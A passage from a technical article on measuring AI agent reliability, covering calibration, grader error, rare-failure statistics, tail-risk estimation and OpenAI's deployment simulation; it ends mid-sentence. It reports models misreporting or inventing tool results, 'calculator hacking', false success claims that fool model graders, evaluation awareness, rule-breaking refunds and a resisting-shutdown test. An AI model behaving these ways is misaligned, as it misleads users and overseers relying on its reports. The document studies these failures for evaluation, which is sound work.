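The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it.

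Suppose three agents each succeed on 80 of 100 tasks.

| | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 80% on every task | 95% on 80 tasks, 20% on the other 20 | 60% on every success, 50% on every failure |
| Successes | 80 of 100 | 76 of the 80, 4 of the 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

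Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 20 tasks will fail. With agent D, the airline could send the 20 low-confidence requests to its staff and catch 16 of the 20 failures. Agent E has the worst Brier score, even though its confidence identifies every failure. The airline could correct E by treating 60% confidence as "yes" and 50% as "no", but no relabelling would make C's confidence identify its failures.

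Real agents have improved more on calibration than on discrimination. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Rising accuracy may explain part of this difference. An agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated when its success rate rises from 60% to 90%, without getting any better at recognising its own failures.

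Training can produce the same pattern. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to predict its own success. Two variants of the training each cut calibration error by about 0.30. They hardly changed how well the model's early confidence separated tasks it could solve from tasks it never solved, although the margins of error were wide. But on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, AUROC over all predictions together rose from 0.52 to between 0.66 and 0.69. So training can improve some discrimination, but good calibration doesn't show that a model has it.

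### How uncertainty passes through a run

Suppose a rebooking takes 20 steps, the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the run succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If they are not, the probability could be anywhere from 80%, when no run contains more than one error, to 99%, when every run with an error has one at all 20 steps.

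Lin and colleagues use a two-step agent to show that calibrated confidence at each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence about the whole run. Both steps depend on the same coin toss, so each succeeds half the time and a confidence of 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25% confidence that the run succeeds. But the run succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

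Other ways of combining confidence across steps are also rough. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the confidence at the last step, the average over all steps and the lowest at any step. In one test of a standard agent that alternates reasoning with actions, their calibration errors were 0.31, 0.29 and 0.26, respectively.

Some steps matter far more than others. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates actions that change the environment, such as cancelling a booking, from actions that only read it. On τ-bench's airline tasks, each additional deviation in an action that changed the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92%. At that rate, a run with an 80% chance of success would drop to about 24%. Yet one such mistake among twenty harmless lookups would barely change an average over all steps.

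An agent can also reduce its uncertainty during a run. If it is unsure whether a fare is refundable, it can look up the fare code, and if it is unsure which booking the customer means, it can ask her. Correcting errors as they happen also helps. In the 20-step example, a check that finds and repairs 80% of errors would lower the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2% and raise the chance of overall success from 82% to 96%.

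Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, built a general framework for this. They take the logarithm of a trajectory's probability, which turns the product of its factors into a sum. The total uncertainty U is then

U(run) = U(start) + Σ_t [U(action_t | history) + U(response_t | history, action_t)]

Estimating uncertainty about a single answer is a special case of estimating it for an agent's run, where the run has one action and no responses. A useful estimate should be higher on average for runs that fail than for runs that succeed. Oh and colleagues describe four technical problems that make such estimates difficult, and test some of them on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi-K2.5.

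One difficulty is choosing how to estimate an agent's uncertainty. Most leading models don't reliably provide token probabilities, repeating long runs takes too much compute, and a model's stated confidence has no theoretical basis. In the retail and phone-support tasks, measures based on token probabilities and on stated confidence predicted success or failure with AUROC between 0.47 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance level.

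Customers and tools also add uncertainty. An agent's model can assign probabilities to the customer's next message, but these differed markedly from the probabilities of the model playing the customer. An agent's estimates of the response terms in the sum may therefore be inaccurate even if its estimates for its own actions are accurate.

Existing methods also handle change over a run badly. Oh and colleagues found that the average uncertainty of the agent's actions was similar in successful and failed runs, and that in phone support, uncertainty fell faster towards the end of failed runs. High uncertainty at a step may also be harmless. For example, the refund agent might be undecided between asking for the customer's surname and asking for her booking number, when either would do.

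Finally, there is little data for testing better methods. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only 4 label every turn of a conversation as good or bad. Most give one label at the end.

Because labels are missing, Lin and colleagues compare the agent's confidence at several checkpoints with the final result. In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, combining all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

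### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

All these measures compare confidence with a verdict on whether the agent succeeded, and the verdict may be wrong. Call a grader's *sensitivity* the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* the share of acceptable runs that it passes. If θ is the true failure rate, the observed rate p includes both the failures it catches and its false alarms:

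p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders.

Suppose the airline's grader flags 5% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. The true failure rate is then 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3.2%. In 1,000 conversations, the grader flags about 31 of the 32 real failures and 19 of the 968 good conversations, so nearly two in five of its flags are false.

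The airline has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from conversations that people have labelled, and small errors in these estimates matter. If it measures specificity on 200 good conversations, the standard error is about one percentage point. The estimated failure rate would be 2.2% with a specificity of 97% and 4.3% with a specificity of 99%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Reusing the same figures for another agent also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on that agent's runs. An update that makes the agent's closing messages more persuasive could change those rates.

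### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark's answer key also acts as a grader, and it can be wrong. Of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, 24 are faulty, and Princeton University lists the faults as wrong answer keys, contradictions in the airline's rules and ambiguous descriptions. Such faults distort confidence measurements as well as scores. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence on each of the 50 tasks and handles 95% of them correctly. If the key rejects the correct result on 12 tasks, the measured success rate drops to about 72%, and the agent appears overconfident by about 23 points even though it is perfectly calibrated.

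Discrimination also gets worse, because some of the agent's most confident successes now count as failures. When the Princeton researchers dropped the 24 faulty tasks, calibration improved more than any other part of the agents' reliability profile, but consistency did not reliably improve.

Running the benchmark more often cannot average out these errors, because the same answer key is wrong in every run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found the errors by reading records of what agents and simulated customers did (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026). They concluded that faulty and ambiguous tasks had understated leading agents' pass^5 (success in all five runs) by nearly 50%. The maintainers have since released a successor, τ³-bench, with corrected tasks.

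### How reliable are model graders?

Companies such as airlines have no prepared goal state for real customers' requests, so many have a language model read each transcript and decide whether the agent did well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such a grader, GPT-4.1-mini, with the benchmark's scoring on 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations. The grader gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations.

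Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations by hand without seeing any grader's verdict. Im estimated from these labels that the model grader wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. Those figures imply that about 43% of conversations really failed and that the grader flagged about 5%. Its sensitivity was about 8% and its specificity was 97%. An observed failure rate of 5% can therefore correspond to a true rate of 3.2% with one grader and 43% with another. The correction formula is unreliable for a grader like this because its denominator is about 0.04. If the estimate of specificity were off by one percentage point, the corrected rate would be 27% or 54% instead of 43%.

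Stronger graders help somewhat. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed a record when the rules forbade any change, and GPT-4.1-mini marked all 11 as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, marked 6 of them as correct. When it was also given the airline's and shop's written rules, it caught all 11, but it also marked as wrong 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

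Im's simple program did as well as the strongest grader, catching all 11 forbidden changes. It checks whether the request called for a change to the records and whether a change took place. Someone must specify in advance which requests call for a change. The program also does not check what the change was, so it would pass the refund documented in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), where an agent refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the rules set the amount at $100.

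Advani found that model graders miss failures partly because they take confident closing language as evidence of success. None of five models with five different prompts separated false claims of success from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The graders were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. A basic classifier that counts words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work.

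Other researchers report much better agreement with people:

- *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, had a model grade runs against a list of criteria. It matched human verdicts on 97% of 100 runs.
- In *iOSWorld* (2026), also about phone agents, the grader's mistakes on 128 runs were nearly balanced, with 79 criteria marked too leniently and 69 too strictly.
- *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave the grader notes listing what the agent should achieve. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.84 and 0.92, though the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

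Much of the gap probably exists because these graders checked specific criteria, whereas Im's had to reach an overall verdict without being told the right result. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which compares different questions about coding agents, supports this explanation. Model graders agreed strongly with people on narrow questions, such as which files the agent had read, but struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions over a whole log. The airline should therefore ask "Did the agent check the customer's identity before opening the booking?" rather than "Did the agent do well?"

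A grader that detects problems is useful only if something acts on its findings. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for taking food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks and did not use the notes. No formula can correct the gate's observed failure rate of zero, because that rate contains no information about how many failures the gate missed.

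People can't give a firm answer to some questions either. When Im and his colleague judged whether agents had complied with the written rules, they agreed on 65% of conversations at first and on 74% after clarifying the criterion. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still only 0.31. None of the graders Im tested did better on this question than a rule that marks every conversation as compliant.

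## How many tests does it take to rule out a rare failure?

Suppose the airline's agent gives a customer's booking details to a stranger once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 200 conversations has only a 0.2% chance of including such a leak, so even a perfect grader would almost certainly find no leaks. Yet an airline with a million conversations a year should expect about ten. Ruling out a rate this high takes a large number of tests, and much of the research on rare failures looks for ways to manage with fewer.

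### When every test passes

Let p be the chance that a run ends in failure, and assume that p is the same for every run and that runs are independent. Then n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the airline sees n clean runs, its 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

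p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean conversations, the airline can claim only that the agent leaks data in at most 1.5% of conversations. Establishing a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean conversations, and an agent that leaks at exactly that rate would still cause about ten leaks in a million conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean conversations.

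### When some tests fail

If k of the n runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With k = 0, this is the equation behind the rule of three. When failures are rare, each one that turns up raises the number of tests needed:

| Failures seen | Upper bound on p | Runs needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
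|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050,000 |

For the airline's original test, with 12 failures in 200 conversations, the bound is about 9.5%. The 95% means that if the airline tested many agents this way, at most 5% would have a true failure rate above their calculated bound. This holds only if the airline fixes the number of runs in advance. If it keeps testing until the figures look good, it will more often get a bound that is too low.

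Statistical model checking applies the same idea to formal specifications. Engineers write the specification as a property of trajectories, such as "the agent never opens a booking before checking the customer's identity". They then sample runs and let a program count how many have the property. To estimate that share to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, they need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

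With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 18,400 runs. It works whatever the true share is, so it has to allow for the worst case, a property that holds in half of all runs. For rare failures, it therefore requires far more runs than necessary. Estimating the share to within 0.00001 would take 18 billion runs, whereas 300,000 runs without a failure are enough for an upper bound of that size.

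### One failure in a billion

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long faced much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this target has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait on average over a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

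One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs had lowered one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed. But finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the last bugs almost never cause a failure.

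They acknowledge an exception to the argument. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs only 1.3 years of testing. A customer-service agent is closer to this case than a flight computer is, because the airline can simulate thousands of conversations at once. The cost of running and judging those conversations limits how many it can test. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of good conversations would raise 6,000 false alarms in 300,000 good conversations.

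Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most critical software often needs to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges the same difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

A clean record proves little by itself, as a Bayesian calculation shows. If the airline initially treats every value of p as equally likely, then after n clean runs the chance that the next m runs are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300,000 clean conversations, the chance of another 300,000 without a leak is only about one half.

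### Adding other evidence to the tests

The usual reply is that testers always know something before they start. For example, engineers may have reviewed the code that protects the bookings and be 90% sure that it makes a leak impossible. Suppose that if they are wrong, the agent leaks in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. By Bayes' rule, 5,000 clean tests raise their confidence from 90% to more than 99.9%. Under the rule of three, they would need far more tests to be that confident.

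However, most of that gain comes from assuming that a flaw would cause frequent leaks. If a flawed guard leaked only once in 100,000 conversations, the same 5,000 tests would raise confidence from 90% to only 90.4%. The conclusion also depends on the initial 90%, which is a judgement about the review. The reply is therefore convincing when engineers can examine a small piece of ordinary code, but weak when the only safeguard is the model's tendency to behave well.

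Redundancy is another source of prior confidence. If two checks each miss a leak once in 1,000 times, and they fail independently, both will miss it only once in a million times. Butler and Finelli rejected this argument for separately written versions of a program, because confirming that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as redundancy was meant to save. *Taxi* found that even agents built on different models share mistakes, which is further reason to doubt that their failures are independent.

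### Forecasting from near misses

An AI agent can pass a test that it came close to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to forecast failures that never occurred in testing. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. For example, a customer's message that drew a harmless reply in testing may still have a 0.01%, 1% or 50% chance of drawing a reply that leaks data.

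The forecast extrapolates the highest of these probabilities. Its steps are:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

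The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which ln S is nearly linear at high scores. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose that in the airline's test, one message in 100 has a leak probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a leak probability above 1%. Then −ln p, where p is the leak probability, falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds again gives a probability of 4.6% for one message in 10,000, and doing so once more gives 13% for one in 100,000, so the airline would have found a serious weakness without seeing a leak.

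Jones and colleagues use the extrapolated line to forecast three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries that users send after release.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers each of the n queries once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

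Aggregate risk can be high even when the other two are low. If each of 100,000 messages has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers then measured the probability that several Claude models from 2024 would give a specific harmful answer to each query. They used test sets of 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes of test set and deployment, 72% of forecasts were that close.

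The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Given the 72%, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses may matter little in practice, since the probabilities were mostly tiny.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so in 72%. In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown, and the researchers looked for the system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) most likely to lead to the bad choice. The method underestimated the risk in 24% of cases in this experiment, while the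 baseline did so in about 90% of cases when the test sets were small.

These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. They also assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and that attackers did not adapt to the model's replies.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got worse results with real users' messages. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

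They traced such errors to two features of the data. The true curve may bend away from the straight line, and the test set may lack a rare kind of input. For instance, if one conversation in 2,000 involves a child travelling alone, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 61% chance of including none. If the agent handles those bookings badly, a line fitted to a test without them won't account for those failures. Jones and colleagues may have done better because all their queries on each topic came from a single set of instructions, and so varied much less than real messages do.

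No forecaster can recover information that the test set lacks, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model rather than the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model so that the forecast from the test set would match the result in the simulated deployment. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

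They also tested an agent that moves through a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. Only 0.15% of layouts had many traps, so most test sets of 96 layouts contained none of these. Training for predictability cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance cut it by a factor of 15. When the forecasts were also corrected, the factors were 52 for predictability training and 26 for ordinary training. A grid with visible traps is much simpler than a conversation with tools and customers, so this is only weak evidence about agents like the airline's.

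### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by sampling from an altered version of the agent that fails often, then weighting each failure to correct for the alteration. Each failure counts as p/q instead of 1, where p is the reply's probability under the real agent and q is its probability under the altered version. Suppose the real agent gives one particular leaking reply with probability 0.0001, so that 1,000 direct samples would probably not include it. If the altered version gives that reply half the time, 1,000 samples from it will contain about 500 leaks, each with a weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.0001, the real agent's rate.

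Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input would make a very small model, with one to four layers, output a particular token. They established the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running more than 4 billion random inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 calls to the model.

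Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that triggered the token, gave the best estimates. A second approach used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. This was more accurate than direct sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a triggering input, even if one exists.

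*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this problem is common for the rarest outputs, where importance sampling often returns an estimate of zero. The paper's alternative, multilevel splitting, reaches a rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the samples that come closest to the event and generates variations on them, so five stages that each keep one sample in ten correspond to a probability of 10⁻⁵. On similarly small models, this usually beat Wu and Hilton's activation method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the activation method could do better because it tended to overestimate, so an airline worried about leaks might reasonably prefer it.

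Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied larger models and whole replies. They first showed that a single test can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

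Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling needs. They made an unsafe copy of each model by shifting its activations towards compliance, and then reweighted the copy's replies. They also found that harmless-looking paraphrases could change the risk by orders of magnitude. With the model Phi-4, rewording one request raised its harm probability from about 1 in a million to 19%. A bound that the airline establishes for one wording may therefore not hold for another.

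Their method requires access to the model's parameters, which an airline renting a model from a provider doesn't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and replies. It applies multilevel splitting to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the first 1,000 replies exceeded 878 tokens. The next two stages raised the threshold to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens, with a tenth of the replies passing each time, and about a third of the final group reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 calls to the model. Direct sampling with the same number of calls would have found about one such reply. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

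Eshra and colleagues present these results as a way to compare models under identical conditions. The figures do not describe ordinary use, because the prompts were 40-token strings that a program derived from random numbers with the help of another model. Switching to a different helper model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

None of these sampling experiments involved a tool-using agent on a long task. Angell and colleagues give a formula for extending their method to conversations. It weights each run by the product of the p/q ratios for the model's turns. The probabilities of the customer's replies cancel because they are the same for the real agent and the altered copy. But products of many ratios vary enormously from run to run. If the average squared ratio is 1.5 at each turn and the turns are independent, the average squared weight reaches about 3,300 after 20 turns,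 and the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to it.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that every run is an independent draw from real use. An airline could reach 300,000 runs by writing 3,000 test conversations and replaying each 100 times, but agents tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. In the extreme case, where the conversation alone determines the result, the replays add no information, so the airline has only 3,000 independent tests and its bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

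Failures can also share a cause. For example, a server fault might occur on one day in 1,000 and make the agent leak data in 1% of that day's conversations. The average leak rate would be 1 in 100,000 conversations, but an airline that ran all 300,000 tests on a single day would have a 99.9% chance of missing the fault. When the fault occurred, an airline with a million conversations a year would have about 27 leaks in one day.

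Finally, testers rarely draw their conversations at random from real ones. If 1 in 1,000 real conversations is of a kind the airline never tested, the agent could fail in all of them, an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000, however many tests it has passed.

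## Do tests predict what an agent does after release?

Suppose the airline wants to move its agent to a newer model, and the new agent breaks a refund rule four times in 200 test conversations. The airline could be wrong to expect a rate of about 2% in next month's conversations, even with a perfect grader and many more tests. The tests may leave out situations that customers bring up or include too many difficult cases, or the agent may recognise them as tests.

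### Why a test result may not carry over

Tests have narrow coverage because people write them for failures they have already thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant a few cells or whole rows. The model assumed whole rows without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user discovered the mistake after running the code and losing data. OpenAI's models found cases like this by searching real conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models.

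Developers also often choose unrepresentative test tasks on purpose. Models rarely fail on ordinary prompts, so developers collect prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts can be hundreds of times higher than in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of OpenAI's difficult prompts about harassment, but that only 0.06% of its replies in real ChatGPT conversations contained harassment.

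Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. It makes a test misleading if the model then behaves better or worse than it would with real users.

### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method meant to reduce all three problems, which tests a new model on real conversations that people had with the old one. Williams and colleagues call it deployment simulation. It has five steps:

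1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a model search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed kind, fix the instructions for a model grader and count how often the behaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
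5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The airline could take 10,000 of last month's customer messages and have the new agent answer each one. If 80 of the answers promised a refund that the rules forbid, the airline would forecast the same error in 0.8% of replies after release. The sample would include situations for which nobody had written a test, roughly as often as they occur in real use. The airline could cover more of these situations by using more computing time, without adding test authors.

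The simulation stops after one reply because nobody knows how the customer would have answered. A mistake that becomes visible only later, like the one in the Excel macro, is therefore easy to miss. The earlier conversation also contains the old agent's words, so if the new agent would have asked for the fare code at the start, the simulation doesn't show what would have happened next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

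They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concerned conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample left out business accounts and companies that connect to the models through their own software, so it contained no conversations with agents like the airline's.

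### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

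The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases across the three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them, and OpenAI's difficult prompts did so in seven. The two methods gave different answers in five cases, and the simulation was right in all of them. Three of these concerned extremism, where no model had given an unsafe reply to any difficult prompt, so the prompts predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

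There is weaker evidence that the simulation predicts actual rates better than difficult prompts do. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer in 6 of the 9 categories that could be compared. If the methods were equally good, an average advantage this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The researchers already knew the results when they corrected errors in their data and calculated that figure, so they do not treat it as confirmation.

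The simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Part of that difference is expected, because a forecast of no change is always off by at least that factor in the first group. A developer also cannot know in advance which rates will change.

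The average score came from a logarithmic penalty. If a forecast is p and the observed rate is f, the penalty is

−[f × ln p + (1 − f) × ln(1 − p)]

This gives common behaviours more weight than rare ones, so the comparison's result depended largely on three categories, which are the first three rows of this table. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
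|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But its forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model does a sum with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web, was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

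Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is also the main evidence that the method can find new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers later showed that an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. However, this is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, because of the same statistical limits that apply to any test of rare failures.

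### What caused the errors

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator. Let F be the forecast, M the rate in this extra simulation and R the real rate. Then

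F / R = (F / M) × (M / R)

F and M come from the same model and simulator, so F/M shows the effect of changed conversations. M and R come from the same model and the same kind of conversations, so M/R shows the effect of the simulated environment. Suppose the airline forecasts 10 wrongful refunds per 1,000 conversations (F), the extra simulation gives 20 (M), and the real figure is 60 (R). Changed conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of two, and the simulated environment by a further factor of three, so the real figure is six times the forecast. If the real figure were 10, the forecast would be correct only because the two errors cancelled.

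For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If the environment had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator forecast. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in the simulation and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helped.

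Engineers can improve a simulator, but they will still be testing on conversations from before the release. Changes in the conversations mattered less here, perhaps because people used successive versions of ChatGPT in similar ways. They could matter much more if the airline gave its agent a new tool for booking hotels, because few of last month's customers would have asked for a hotel. Misbehaviour rates also vary within a single deployment, so using the most recent conversations may help with gradual changes.

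### Replaying an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's run requires a source of tool results as well as the text of the conversation, because the new agent may look up a booking that the old agent never opened. Williams and colleagues point out that rebuilding every outside system is often infeasible, and that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

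They had a second language model play the tools instead. They tested this on about 120,000 trajectories in which OpenAI's own staff had used its coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 produced the new ones, and GPT-5.4 also played the tools. The model playing the tools had four aids:

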